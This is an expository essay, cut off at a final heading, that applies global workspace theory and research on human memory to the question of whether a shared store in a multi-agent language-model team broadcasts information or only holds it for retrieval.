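# Whether a Shared Agent Memory Store Is a Broadcast Workspace or a Long-Term Memory

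## Global workspaces, long-term memory and shared stores in agent teams

Developers often set several language models to work on one job. Each model runs as an agent, meaning a program calls it in a loop, gives it instructions and tools, and feeds the results of its actions back to it. The agents work separately, so developers commonly add a shared store, an external memory that every agent can read and write. Global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, distinguishes information that a mind is actively broadcasting to its many parts from information that stays in long-term memory until something retrieves it. A shared store could correspond to either, and the difference affects how well the team works.

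Suppose five agents are repairing a program, each working on a different part. The agent rewriting the login code finds that the test server is down. It writes a note to the shared store saying that until the server is back, a failed test is not evidence of a bug. Ten minutes later, the agent fixing the date parser runs its tests, and they fail. The parser is correct, but an agent that has not read the note may well conclude that it is broken and start rewriting good code.

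The date-parser agent had the information in the sense that the note was in a store it could read, and a single well-chosen query would have fetched it. In another sense it had only the means of finding the information, because nothing in its work on dates gave it a reason to look for news about servers. The phrase "shared memory" covers both senses.

### The theory and where it came from

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. It starts from a mismatch between the small capacity of conscious thought and the vast number of specialised processes that the rest of the brain runs in parallel, nearly all of them unconscious. People can keep about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, and someone who hears a different story in each ear can follow only one. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) treats this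 mismatch as the central puzzle and argues that conscious thought exists to give the specialised processes access to one another.

In a global workspace, many specialist processors work in parallel, each on its own kind of material, such as faces or grammar. Their results compete for a place in the small shared workspace, which then broadcasts the winning content to the specialists at large, including those that had no part in producing it. *Baars (1988) quotes* (University at Buffalo, 2009), a set of extracts from Baars, adds that specialists can also cooperate to get a message into the workspace, that no central executive hands out the work, and that a broadcast reaches the processors "that can understand the message".

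Specialists could instead write to each other directly, an arrangement that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, call a pairwise architecture. Direct messages work well when the sender can identify who needs the information, but often it can't. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, compare broadcast to a fire alarm, which should reach everybody because no one can predict exactly who will have to respond, and which each hearer interprets according to local conditions. Similarly, the login agent cannot predict which of the four other agents will run tests next, and news that the server is down requires different responses from an agent about to run a test and an agent writing documentation.

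Applying the workspace idea to software is not much of a stretch, because the idea came from software. Baars modelled the workspace partly on blackboard systems, early AI programs in which specialist routines posted partial results on a common data structure and read those of others. Baars and colleagues trace the wider architecture to the groups that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led, and the term "global workspace" to AI. This origin also left the idea ambiguous. In 1988 Baars likened the workspace both to a blackboard in a classroom and to a television station. A pupil has to look at a blackboard, whereas a station transmits whether or not anyone has asked for the programme, and the test-server case depends on this difference. Baars also wrote that a workspace "is just a memory in which different systems can perform operations", so a store that is called a memory may still be a workspace.

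Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux gave the theory a neural form in 1998. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, review the evidence for it. On this account the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, spread over many regions of the cortex, which receive signals from specialised areas and send signals back down to them. When a content wins, one subset of these neurons switches on suddenly and together while inhibition silences the others, an event that the theory's proponents call ignition. Experimenters have compared trials on which people notice a stimulus with trials on which they miss it. Brain activity on the two kinds of trial splits apart about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, and the processing before that point can be fully intact even when the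 person notices nothing. So the brain has worked on the missed stimulus too, and what differs is how far the result has travelled. A note that one agent has written and no other has read is in a comparable state. (Researchers still disagree about whether one of the later brain waves reflects awareness itself or processing that follows it. That dispute is about how to detect a broadcast in a brain, and it leaves the functional outline as it was.)

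Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, asks what makes a driver aware of a low-fuel light when the car is not. His answer is that current machines rely on separate programs and databases, so one program may have information that the others run without. This pattern is typical of unconscious processing in the human brain, and it also fairly describes the five agents at twenty past two.

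### Long-term memory

Psychologists use "long-term memory" for a very large and lasting store. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, describes it as holding information from more than about 20 seconds ago, with no apparent limit except how much a person can take in over a lifetime. Working memory, which holds what a person is using at the moment, has room for about four chunks and loses them after 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. People encode some of what is in working memory into long-term memory, and they retrieve some of what is in long-term memory for present use.

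Long-term memory includes both skills and habits, which shape behaviour without any act of recall, and memory for facts and past episodes. Notes in a store resemble the second kind, whose contents mostly lie idle. Someone may know an old address for decades without using it until they need it for a form. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) call such information latent, meaning that the nervous system holds it, for instance in strengthened memory traces, but no current activity represents it.

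Psychologists disagree about whether short-term and long-term memory are separate stores. Some hold that short-term memory is the part of long-term memory that is currently active. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (Norris, 2017) argues that activation alone cannot explain short-term memory, since people can repeat a nonsense word they have never met, and can remember the sequence 1, 3, 1, which takes more than activating what they already know about the digits 1 and 3. The test-server case does not depend on who is right. Filing the note was not enough on either view, because before anyone can use it, the note has to move from one store to the other or become active within a single store.

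Nor does the theory treat workspace and long-term memory as rivals. Dehaene and Naccache list long-term memory among five kinds of system that connect to the workspace, next to perception, movement, evaluation and attention. Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, show the two at work in one piece of software, an agent called IDA that assigned sailors to new tours of duty and negotiated with them in ordinary language. IDA ran in cycles:

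1. It interpreted an incoming message and put the result in a buffer.
2. The contents of the buffer served as cues, which automatically retrieved associated material from long-term memory.
3. Small programs inspected everything now in view, formed coalitions around what seemed relevant or urgent, and competed for the workspace.
4. The workspace broadcast the winning coalition's content, which recruited other programs to choose and carry out an action.

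IDA also stored the broadcast content in a memory of recent episodes, so a fact could move from storage to broadcast and back into storage. But whatever IDA retrieved from long-term memory at the second step was only a candidate for broadcast, and IDA might never broadcast it.

### Agents, contexts and stores

An agent's context is the text that its language model receives when it produces its next output. Apart from what training has fixed in the model, the context is all that the model has to go on. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the action that agent $i$ takes at step $t$ as

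$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, \mathcal{Q})$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, $o_t^i$ is what the agent observes, $m_t^i$ is whatever its memory has supplied for this step, and $\pi_i$ is the agent's way of turning these into an action. The store itself, $\mathcal{M}_t$, does not appear in the formula. It gets in through a retrieval step,

$$m_t^i = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t^i, \mathcal{Q})$$

which builds a query from the agent's present situation and returns what matches. Retrieval need not happen at every step. Hu and colleagues note that some systems retrieve once, at the start of a task, and leave $m_t^i$ empty from then on. In a system of that kind, a date-parser agent that started work at one o'clock could not receive by this route a note written at ten past two, however faithfully the store kept it.

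Stores differ in how agents retrieve their contents. A vector store is a database that converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts a query in the same way and returns the few entries whose numbers are closest. If the date-parser agent asks about leap years, it will get notes about leap years and most likely won't get the server note. Designers can add other criteria. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Smallville, a simulated town where each agent ranks its own memories by a weighted sum of importance, recency and relevance and considers only those that rank high enough. With this ranking, a query might also return a recent, important note about something else.

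A scratchpad is a persistent file or document in which agents keep notes. An agent doesn't need a well-chosen query to find the server note, because it will come across the note if it reads the whole file, even while looking for something else. But the agent does have to open the file, and if it last read the file at one, it has to open it again after ten past two.

Both are forms of pull, in which the receiver starts the delivery. In push, the sender or the system starts it by placing content in the receiver's context without being asked. In a push design for the five agents, the software that runs the team would insert the server note into the other four agents' contexts before each one's next step. In the notation above, the note would arrive as part of the observation $o_t^i$, without a query. Some real systems blur the distinction, for example by automatically running a search before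 every step and pasting the results into the agent's context. The agent doesn't request anything, but what it receives still depends on how well the stored notes match its current task, and a note about a server may match poorly.

Delivery does not guarantee use, either. An agent can have the server note in its context and still rewrite the parser. Uptake is an agent's use of delivered content, and the evidence for it is a change in what the agent does. In this example, the agent would wait for the server instead of editing the code.

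### The two questions

Under the theory, whether a particular store is a broadcast workspace or a long-term memory depends on whether its contents are sent to the agents or retrieved by query. If the system pushed new notes into every agent's context, agents would no longer need to ask for them, which is a large part of what the theory means by broadcast but probably not all of it. In the theory, contents also compete for limited space in the workspace. A system that copies every note to every agent has no such competition, and it soon fills the agents' contexts.

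Both questions are about architecture, meaning which information reaches which processes and how. They leave open whether a system with a workspace would have experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself. The theory's proponents differ on how the two relate. Baars's 1988 formulation has conscious experience "closely associated with" a global workspace, whereas Dehaene holds that global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. Mashour and colleagues say the importance of the distinction is hotly debated, and they discuss only conscious access unless they specify otherwise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read the theory as a theory of phenomenal consciousness and argue that, if it is correct, developers could easily make language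 agents conscious, if they are not conscious already. Their argument assumes that the theory is true of experience and that the right functional organisation is enough for experience in a machine. Inspecting a store cannot establish either assumption, but someone who rejects both can still use the theory to determine whether the date-parser agent had the news about the server. Finding that a team's store is a long-term memory also does not show that the team's agents lack experiences, since one of them might have a workspace of its own.

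## How the theory tells broadcast contents from stored ones

A human nervous system holds a great deal of information that its owner can never become conscious of. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) explain why by stating explicitly how global workspace theory distinguishes broadcast information from stored information. To reach the workspace, information must be active and have two-way connections with the workspace.

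### Active, and connected both ways

Information is active when a population of neurons is firing in a pattern that carries it. This firing can immediately influence whatever those neurons connect to. A strengthened connection between two cells can't do that on its own, since it only shapes the signals that later pass through it. Requiring information to be active therefore excludes everything the brain holds only in its wiring. Dehaene and Naccache give the example of locating a sound, which people do partly by using the slight delay between its reaching one ear and the other. The lengths of certain nerve connections in the brainstem encode this time difference. People rely on this information but can't introspect on it. Similarly, a speaker notices that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to observe how the brain detected the error.

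Mental arithmetic is a partial exception. Someone multiplying 32 by 47 can report the main steps, because the brain produces them one after another as active representations of goals and partial results. But they can't report how they got 14 from 2 and 7.

The two-way connections form a loop in which active neurons send signals up to the workspace and the workspace sends amplification back down, so each keeps the other going. Information can be active, and can even steer behaviour, without such a loop. In some visual illusions, two objects of equal length look unequal because of what surrounds them, yet people who reach quickly for one open their fingers to about its true size. The circuits that guide the hand use the right measurement while the person sincerely reports the wrong one. If people have to wait briefly before reaching, their grip drifts towards the illusion. Dehaene and Naccache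 take this as a sign that the accurate measurement can't survive a delay without becoming conscious. The agent rewriting the login code was in a comparable position just before it wrote its note. It had the information that the test server was down and could act on it, but the other four agents could not.

Meeting both requirements makes broadcast possible but doesn't guarantee it. The brain must also amplify the activity and sustain it, for at least about 100 milliseconds on Dehaene and Naccache's estimate, so that many other processes can use it. The same circuit may therefore contribute to the workspace at one moment and not at the next, so on this view the workspace has no fixed boundary. Content becomes available to the other processes where it already is, in its original format, rather than moving to a special display area. Names and locations are therefore unreliable evidence of broadcast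 for someone inspecting software, since a folder called "workspace" may hold files that nobody opens.

Stored memories fail the activity requirement, but people can still remember things consciously because, according to Dehaene and Naccache, long-term memory circuits "reinstate past workspace states". Recall makes neurons fire again in something like their earlier pattern, and this new activity can enter the workspace while the trace itself stays in the connections between neurons. Long-term memorisation is also one of the processes that can use whatever the workspace makes available. Memory therefore supplies contents to the workspace and receives contents from it, but is not itself the workspace. A vector store works in much the same way. When an agent searches it, a copy of the note appears in that agent's context, and the record in the database remains inactive.

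### Activity that falls short of broadcast

A lot of brain processing happens outside the workspace. *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) sorts it by how strong the stimulus is and whether attention is available for it.

Subliminal processing occurs when the stimulus is too weak to set off ignition, as when an experimenter flashes a word and immediately covers it with a mask. The word can still speed up a response to a related word, but this effect fades within a second or two, and attending to the masked word doesn't make it visible.

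In preconscious processing, the stimulus is strong enough to become conscious, but attention is occupied elsewhere. The standard demonstration is the attentional blink, in which people still processing one target in a rapid stream often miss the next. For roughly the first 180 milliseconds, the visual response to a missed word was essentially the same as the response to a seen word. A local buffer can keep such a stimulus active for a few hundred milliseconds. The stimulus may enter the workspace when the workspace becomes free, or a later stimulus may erase it first. Conscious processing requires both a strong enough stimulus and attention. Activity then spreads to the parietal and frontal regions and can last as long as the person wants to maintain it.

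It is tempting to call an unread note preconscious, and Freud's use of the word would allow it, since he applied it to anything that can easily become conscious. Dehaene and colleagues mean something much narrower. A preconscious content is active now, with enough activation to get in, and only a lack of attention holds it up. All three of their categories describe activity, so an idle database record belongs to none of them. A better match would be a message that the software has already sent to an agent and that the agent will receive when its current step ends. (Whether being accessible already counts as being available is a dispute of its own. There is also disagreement about experience: Dehaene, in *Historical outlook and main aspects of the global neuronal workspace model*, the opening lecture of his 2026 course, acknowledges that Victor Lamme, Ned Block and others take preconscious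 states to be experiences that people can't report.)

Recent recordings from monkeys suggest that a content can reach the frontal cortex without spreading further. In *The relationship between consciousness and working memory*, the last lecture of the same course, Dehaene presented work by Hao Zhou, Liping Wang and colleagues that was still in preparation. Three monkeys saw two locations, each shown for 17 milliseconds and then masked, and had to reproduce the sequence. In the prefrontal cortex, one pattern of activity grew in proportion to the contrast of the stimulus and appeared whether or not the animal answered correctly. The patterns that held the locations in working memory switched on in an all-or-none way, and on error trials no information about the stimulus reached them. Dehaene leaves open whether the early activity is purely unconscious or reflects a fleeting impression. In either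 case, the content reached a region central to the workspace, but this was not enough for the rest of the system to use it.

### How broadcast and recall feed each other

The neural account gives memory two roles but doesn't explain how they work together over time. IDA, the Navy's job-assignment program, shows how they can, because its designers had to decide the order of events. In the cycle set out earlier, IDA retrieves memories, then broadcasts, then stores what it broadcast. A broadcast therefore prompts further recall only indirectly, through the events it causes.

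Baars and Franklin trace this through a person who reads a seven-digit telephone number and agrees to remember it for thirty seconds:

1. The workspace broadcasts the number, and recent memory stores it.
2. The person says "yes" and hears the word. This new percept cues recall of the number from recent memory.
3. The recalled number wins the competition, and the workspace broadcasts it again.
4. The broadcast recruits the routines for inner speech. The person hears the number in their head, and that sound becomes the next cue.

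The last two steps repeat until the thirty seconds are up. The number seems to the person to stay in mind throughout, but in the model it is broadcast several separate times, and stored and retrieved between broadcasts.

*The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, by Franklin, Baars and colleagues (2005), distinguishes automatic recall, which happens unconsciously in every cycle, from voluntary recall, which follows a conscious goal and can take several cycles. In an agent team, an agent that decides to search the store does something like voluntary recall. Software that searches the store before every step does something like automatic recall, so in IDA's terms the text it pastes in is retrieved, not broadcast, even though no agent asked for it.

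For long-term memory, Franklin and colleagues chose a mechanism that closely resembles a vector store. It is a modified form of sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva devised in the 1980s. Each address is a string of 1,000 bits, and the program sets up storage at a random sample of about a million ($2^{20}$) of the $2^{1000}$ possible addresses. It writes each item to every storage location whose address differs from the item's address by fewer than a set number of bits, which is about a thousand locations. To recall an item, it finds the locations near a cue and takes a majority vote among them on each bit of the answer. It can use the answer as a new cue and repeat until the result stops changing, so an incomplete or noisy cue often works.

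Like a vector store, Kanerva's memory retrieves content that is close to a cue, but it returns a blend of everything stored nearby, while a vector store returns the original records. IDA's designers built the system around a global workspace, used similarity search for its long-term memory, and placed that memory outside the workspace. Their design is evidence about how proponents of the theory understand its parts. It is much weaker evidence about brains, because Franklin and colleagues present IDA as a source of hypotheses with only qualitative support from experiments.

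IDA's memory of recent episodes sits between the buffers and long-term memory, and its contents fade over hours. Franklin and colleagues argue that people need such a memory too, because long-term memory blurs similar events together. Without it, someone looking for their car would have to pick out this morning's parking space from hundreds of others. A shared store that keeps only today's notes would be a memory of this kind. Although short-lived, its notes would stay idle until a cue retrieved them, as they would in long-term memory.

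### The Conscious Turing Machine

Lenore and Manuel Blum, who work in theoretical computer science, turned the workspace idea into a formal machine. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) defines the Conscious Turing Machine as a structure with seven parts:

$$\text{CTM} = \langle \text{STM}, \text{LTM}, \text{Down-Tree}, \text{Up-Tree}, \text{Links}, \text{Input}, \text{Output} \rangle$$

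Short-term memory (STM) contains exactly one chunk of information at every tick of a central clock, $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots, T$, and that chunk is the machine's entire conscious content at that moment. Long-term memory (LTM) is a collection of processors $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each with its own memory. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) sets $N$ above ten million. The processors submit chunks to a competition that runs through the Up-Tree, and the Down-Tree carries the winning chunk back to all of them.

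The theory uses familiar names in unusual ways. Long-term memory is the audience, and it does all the computing. Short-term memory is the stage, which Blum and Blum (2024) call "not much of a memory at all" in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*. A processor's memory contents stay private unless it wins the competition or sends them over a link, a direct channel to another processor that bypasses the stage. Communication by link is unconscious by definition.

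In the machine, the broadcast has taken place once all the long-term memory processors have received the chunk. *Viewpoint* (2023) defines conscious awareness as this reception, so a chunk that has won the competition but has not yet arrived doesn't satisfy the definition. For agent teams, what reached the agents therefore matters much more than when it was posted.

Recall is more direct in Blum and Blum's model than in IDA. In their example, someone is trying to place an acquaintance. One processor retrieves the fact that the two of them met in a neuroscience class. That fact wins the competition for the stage and is broadcast to every processor. The broadcast prompts a different processor to retrieve the fact that the acquaintance is interested in consciousness, which is then broadcast too. No processor needs a record of which other processor holds the useful memory. Retrieving the test-server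 note requires a mechanism of this kind.

If the five agents are the processors, and their contexts and private notes are their memories, a shared database has no obvious place among the seven parts. It can't be the stage, because it holds thousands of items and broadcasts none of them. It isn't a processor either, unless a program attached to it enters its contents in the competition. When the date-parser agent queries the database and gets a note that the login agent wrote, the exchange looks most like a link, because information passes from one agent to another without going through a stage.

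The machine's strict broadcast rules are stipulated, and nobody has shown that real broadcasts are so complete. The 2020 paper allows that human short-term memory can hold several chunks, and Dehaene and Naccache require only that a content become accessible to multiple other processes. A system could push three notes at a time to four of its five agents and still do much of what the theory means by broadcasting. The formal version describes an ideal that real systems can approach by degrees.

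### Memories that go silent

In the Conscious Turing Machine, a chunk is either on the stage or in some processor's memory. Most researchers long drew a similar line in the brain. They assumed that people were conscious of whatever they held in mind for a few seconds, and that the neurons carrying it kept firing throughout. Experiments over the past decade or so have cast doubt on both assumptions.

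In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017), Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues flashed a square at one of 20 positions on a circle and then masked it. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the 17 participants reported where it had been, guessing if necessary, and rated how clearly they had seen it. They chose the exact position on 69.1% of the trials where they said they had seen the square, and on 22.4% of those where they said they had seen nothing. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Accuracy for unseen squares was still 21.1% after the full four-second delay, and a distracting square shown during the delay had no measurable effect. In a second experiment, participants also had to remember one or five digits. They still located 25.6% of the unseen squares, although remembering five digits made their answers less precise.

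This could have two ordinary explanations. Participants might have glimpsed the square and wrongly labelled it unseen, or they might have made a quick guess and consciously remembered it. Trübutschek and colleagues tested both by measuring the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. When participants had seen the square, the power of rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second fell over the front of the head and stayed low for the whole delay. Nothing comparable happened when they had not seen it, even if they then chose the right position. On unseen trials, the sensor signals carried information about the square's location for only about half a second. If participants had been remembering a guess, the position they later reported should have been detectable during the delay, but it was detectable only at the time of the response.

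To explain how any memory survived, the team simulated a network based on a 2008 model by Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks. In the model, a brief burst of firing temporarily strengthens the connections among the cells that code for a location. The cells then fall silent while the strengthening fades, with a decay constant of four seconds in the simulation. Near the end of the delay, all the cells receive the same signal, and the cells with strengthened connections respond most readily. With the mask set near a critical strength, the stored location reactivated spontaneously during the delay in 2,035 of 4,000 simulated trials, and recall in those trials was nearly accurate. In the other trials, the network stayed silent until the recall signal but still performed better than chance.

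The recall signal carries no information about the memory it is supposed to bring back, whereas someone trying to recall an old address from long-term memory needs a cue related to it. Other teams have revived silent memories in people with pulses unrelated to their content, including bursts of visual noise and magnetic stimulation of the brain.

Silent storage may hold more than a single location. In a later experiment with 38 participants, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019), in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, found that unseen locations could survive a 2.5-second delay along with the order in which they had appeared. The 2017 paper had suggested that people probably couldn't transform a silent memory without activating it, and the team went on to test this. *Put your activity-silent non-conscious working memory to work* (2019), an account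 from CEA, the French research organisation whose laboratory ran the study, describes how a faint square appeared at one of 24 positions. Halfway through a three-second delay, a symbol told participants either to report that position or to rotate it by 120 degrees in a given direction. They beat chance even when they had to rotate a square they had not seen.

The brain recordings suggested that the manipulation was conscious, although that result by itself would suggest it was unconscious. Before the instruction, the unseen location had left almost no detectable activity. Around the time of the instruction, the rhythm change that marks conscious processing appeared on unseen trials as well as seen ones. A location also became readable from the recordings, then shifted to the rotated position. Dehaene interprets this to mean that participants consciously tried to recover the location and rotated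 what they had recovered, while still believing that they had not seen the square.

Agents face a similar restriction, in that no agent can combine the server note with a failed test until it reads the note from the store. The parallel isn't perfect, because a database can merge duplicates or re-sort records without any agent reading them.

The evidence that the brain holds unseen contents without activity is not settled. *Working Memory and Consciousness*, a review, objects that the 2017 study, like similar studies, relies on participants' own ratings of what they saw. Failing to detect activity from outside the skull also doesn't prove that there is none. *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* reports three experiments in which another group hid images from awareness and used a cue to mark one of two images as relevant. Patterns of brain activity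 showed that the brain kept only the relevant image when people were conscious of the images, but kept both when they were not. This fits the idea that selection belongs to conscious processing, but it also suggests that some unseen contents leave detectable activity.

Direct recordings from neurons are stronger evidence for silent periods. In a 2024 study by Matthew Panichello, Tirin Moore and colleagues, which Dehaene discusses at length, monkeys remembered a location for about a second and a half while probes recorded from hundreds of prefrontal cells. The activity looked continuous when averaged over many trials, but on single trials it switched between an "on" state, from which the researchers could read the location, and an "off" state, in which they could not read it from the remaining firing. The apparent strength of connections between cells also depended on which location the monkey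 was remembering. Other parts of the brain might have kept the content active during the gaps, but gaps across so many prefrontal cells are hard to reconcile with continuous firing there.

In 2026, Dehaene holds that a content is non-conscious whenever its active code disappears from the workspace, even if the person saw it clearly a moment earlier and can bring it back a moment later. He allows that short-term memory may rest on dormant traces, which have no sharp boundary with long-term memory, but maintains that only active representations can be manipulated. He therefore still draws the line between active and latent contents where he and Naccache drew it in 2001, though he now places some of what psychologists call working memory on the latent side. Recent use of a content therefore doesn't prove that it is being broadcast.

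The table applies these three states to the server note. Its last column is an analogy in which each agent counts as a single receiver. It is a separate question whether text in an agent's context is also broadcast inside the language model. Dehaene and Naccache discussed that question in a 2026 commentary on Anthropic's model Claude.

| State | How the brain holds the content | How long it lasts | What the content can do meanwhile | What brings it back into use | Closest case in the team of five agents |
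|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active and broadcast | Firing neurons in a two-way loop with the workspace | As long as the loop keeps going | Guide action, enter into reasoning and pass into memory | Nothing; it is already in use | The server note is in every agent's context at its next step |
| Latent but recently used | Temporary changes in the strength of connections | Seconds | Nothing until it is active again | A signal that need not match the content | The note has left an agent's context but is on a short list that the software reloads at the next prompt, whatever the prompt is about |
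| Long-term | Lasting changes in connections | Up to a lifetime | Nothing until it is active again | A cue connected with the content | The note is in a vector store, and no agent has searched for anything like it |

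## Whether being able to look something up counts as availability

The best argument for calling a searchable store a workspace relies on the word "available". An influential 2023 list of conditions for a global workspace, by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, defines global broadcast as "availability of information in the workspace to all modules" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini). Modules are specialised systems that can work in parallel. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), similarly describes the workspace as a clearing-house that gathers information from modules and makes it accessible to them. A shared vector store seems to do this, since all five agents in the repair team can write to it and read any record in it.

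The store's size may not be a strong objection to calling it a workspace, even though it holds thousands of notes and a workspace is supposed to be small. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. They think this person would be conscious of far more, so they don't require the workspace to have a fixed size, although they still require contents to compete for entry. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* also allows that a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without any special workspace.

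The argument therefore depends on what "available" means. A note is retrievable if some query would return it. It is delivered to an agent if it is already in that agent's context, ready for use at the next step. If $S(q)$ is the set of records that the store returns for a query $q$, and $C_t^i$ is the text in agent $i$'s context at step $t$, then for a note $x$:

$$\text{retrievable: } x \in S(q) \text{ for some } q \qquad\qquad \text{delivered: } x \in C_t^i$$

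The whole team could retrieve the server note from 2:10, when the login agent wrote it. When the date-parser agent's tests failed at 2:20, that agent could still retrieve the note, but nothing had delivered it. Retrievability doesn't depend on what an agent is doing, so the note is as retrievable for an agent about to search for news of the server as for one that never will.

### Three published conditions

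Butlin and colleagues' wording fits either meaning of "available". If retrievable notes count as available, a pull-only store meets their broadcast condition. But two other parts of their account suggest they mean something stronger. They infer from the broadcast condition that information must flow back from the workspace to the modules that feed it and influence their processing, which an unread record does not do. They also require that the system can use its workspace to query modules one after another, whereas in a team with a vector store, the agents query the store.

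*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) is more specific, because it proposes a way to build a workspace out of neural networks. Each module represents its material as numbers in its own format. When attention selects a module, the system copies its content into the workspace and immediately translates it into the formats of all the other modules. These translations go into internal copies that the workspace keeps for each module. VanRullen and Kanai call the content "available" to every module at this point, but they add that a module may not use it. The content enters the module itself only if the module is connected to the workspace at that moment, for instance because the task requires it.

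This helps the store's defender a little, since it means that content can be available to a module that has not yet taken it in. But by that point the system has selected the content, translated it and made a copy for each module. The closest equivalent in the repair team would be an inbox for each agent, which the software fills with the server note and which the agent's next prompt may or may not include. A vector store also converts a new note into numbers, but it makes no copy for any agent until a query arrives. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's summary of this condition leaves out the internal copies and sends the content straight into the modules, which makes the condition sound stricter than it is.)

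Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require the workspace to broadcast its contents "back to sufficiently many of the system's modules". They don't require broadcast to all modules, because a conscious system would hardly become unconscious if engineers added one module that could send information to the workspace but receive nothing back. A team of five agents could therefore leave one out and still broadcast to the other four. A pull-only store would still fail the requirement, because the workspace has to do the sending, however many recipients there are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the workspace as a central repository of available information, but they say that it must also transmit information back to the processors, which a vector store doesn't do.

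The table applies the three broadcast conditions to a pull-only store. It omits these researchers' other requirements, such as competition for entry.

| Broadcast condition | What it requires | Verdict if retrievable notes count as available | Verdict if only delivered notes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and colleagues | Workspace information is available to all modules | Passes | Fails |
| VanRullen and Kanai | The system copies content in and immediately broadcasts it to all other modules | Fails, because nothing happens after the copying | Fails |
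| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | The workspace broadcasts content back to sufficiently many modules | Passes only if allowing a search counts as broadcasting | Fails |

Suppose, though, that four of the five agents happen to search for news of the server within the same minute. The note is then in four contexts, much as it would be after a broadcast. But it got there through four separate searches, and the next note may not reach any of the agents.

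These differences in wording don't divide the field into rival camps. Chalmers, VanRullen and Kanai all co-wrote the later journal paper by Butlin and colleagues, which *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) lists as *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. Some summaries of the theory mention use as well as delivery. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), for example, describes contents that can be broadcast widely by the workspace and used by the specialised modules.

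### Direct availability

Philosophers worked on this distinction before anyone applied it to language models. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) defines a state as access-conscious when its content is "poised" for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block contrasts this with blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter asks whether a line in that area is vertical or horizontal, some of them guess reliably.

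Block does not count these guesses as access. The patient can't reason from the fact that the line is vertical until he has heard his own guess and believed it, and by then he is in a different mental state. The date-parser agent is in much the same position. The right prompt would retrieve the information, but the agent would then be reasoning from a search result in its context. Until then, the database record doesn't affect what the agent does.

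Bringsjord (1997), in *Consciousness by the lights of logic and commonsense*, objected that being poised was far too easy, since a database program on his laptop met all of Block's conditions. But that program drew conclusions from the formulas it stored, so those formulas were premises in its own reasoning. Block holds that access is relative to a system and depends on what a representation does in that system. A note can be poised for the program that manages a database without being poised for any of the agents that could search it.

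In *Availability*, a commentary on Block's article, Chalmers (1997) proposes a modified criterion, "direct availability for global control". A content meets it if the system can use the content directly to guide a wide range of behaviour, especially deliberate behaviour. He includes "direct" to exclude contents that a person could retrieve with some work but is not conscious of. A record in a vector store fits that description fairly well.

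However, Chalmers doesn't require anyone to be using the content. Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Chalmers's account, the noise was directly available all along, but the person hadn't accessed it. Likewise, a server note in the date-parser agent's context is available before the agent acts on it. The store's defender is therefore right that availability concerns what a system can do, but "direct" limits how much the system may have to do before it can use the content.

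Block later combined the two ideas in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. Block writes that a representation in the workspace has actually been sent there, and that the systems that consume it can use it without further processing. Nothing has sent the server note to the date-parser agent, and the agent could use it only after composing a query, running a search and reading the results.

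A classic experiment by George Sperling shows why actual availability matters. Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters but could name only about four. If a tone just after the display told them which row to report, they could name nearly every letter in that row, whichever row it was. So any of the letters could be retrieved with the right cue, although people could not report them all.

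The experiment started a long dispute about what people experience. Block argues that people experience all or almost all of the letters. Dehaene and Naccache think that people experience only the few that enter the workspace, and mistake easy access to the others for seeing them. Chalmers suggests that every letter was directly available until reporting some of them made the rest unavailable. But Block and his opponents agree that the workspace itself held only about four letters. This agreement is more useful for classifying a store than resolving the dispute about experience would be.

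Block calls contents narrowly accessible if they are already in the workspace. Broad accessibility also covers contents that are in contact with the workspace and would enter it if the person attended to them. He rejects the broad sense as a criterion of consciousness because attention can amplify representations that everyone agrees are unconscious. An idle database record is probably not accessible even in the broad sense, because it is inactive and so not in contact with the workspace in Dehaene and Naccache's sense.

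### If everything retrievable were already broadcast

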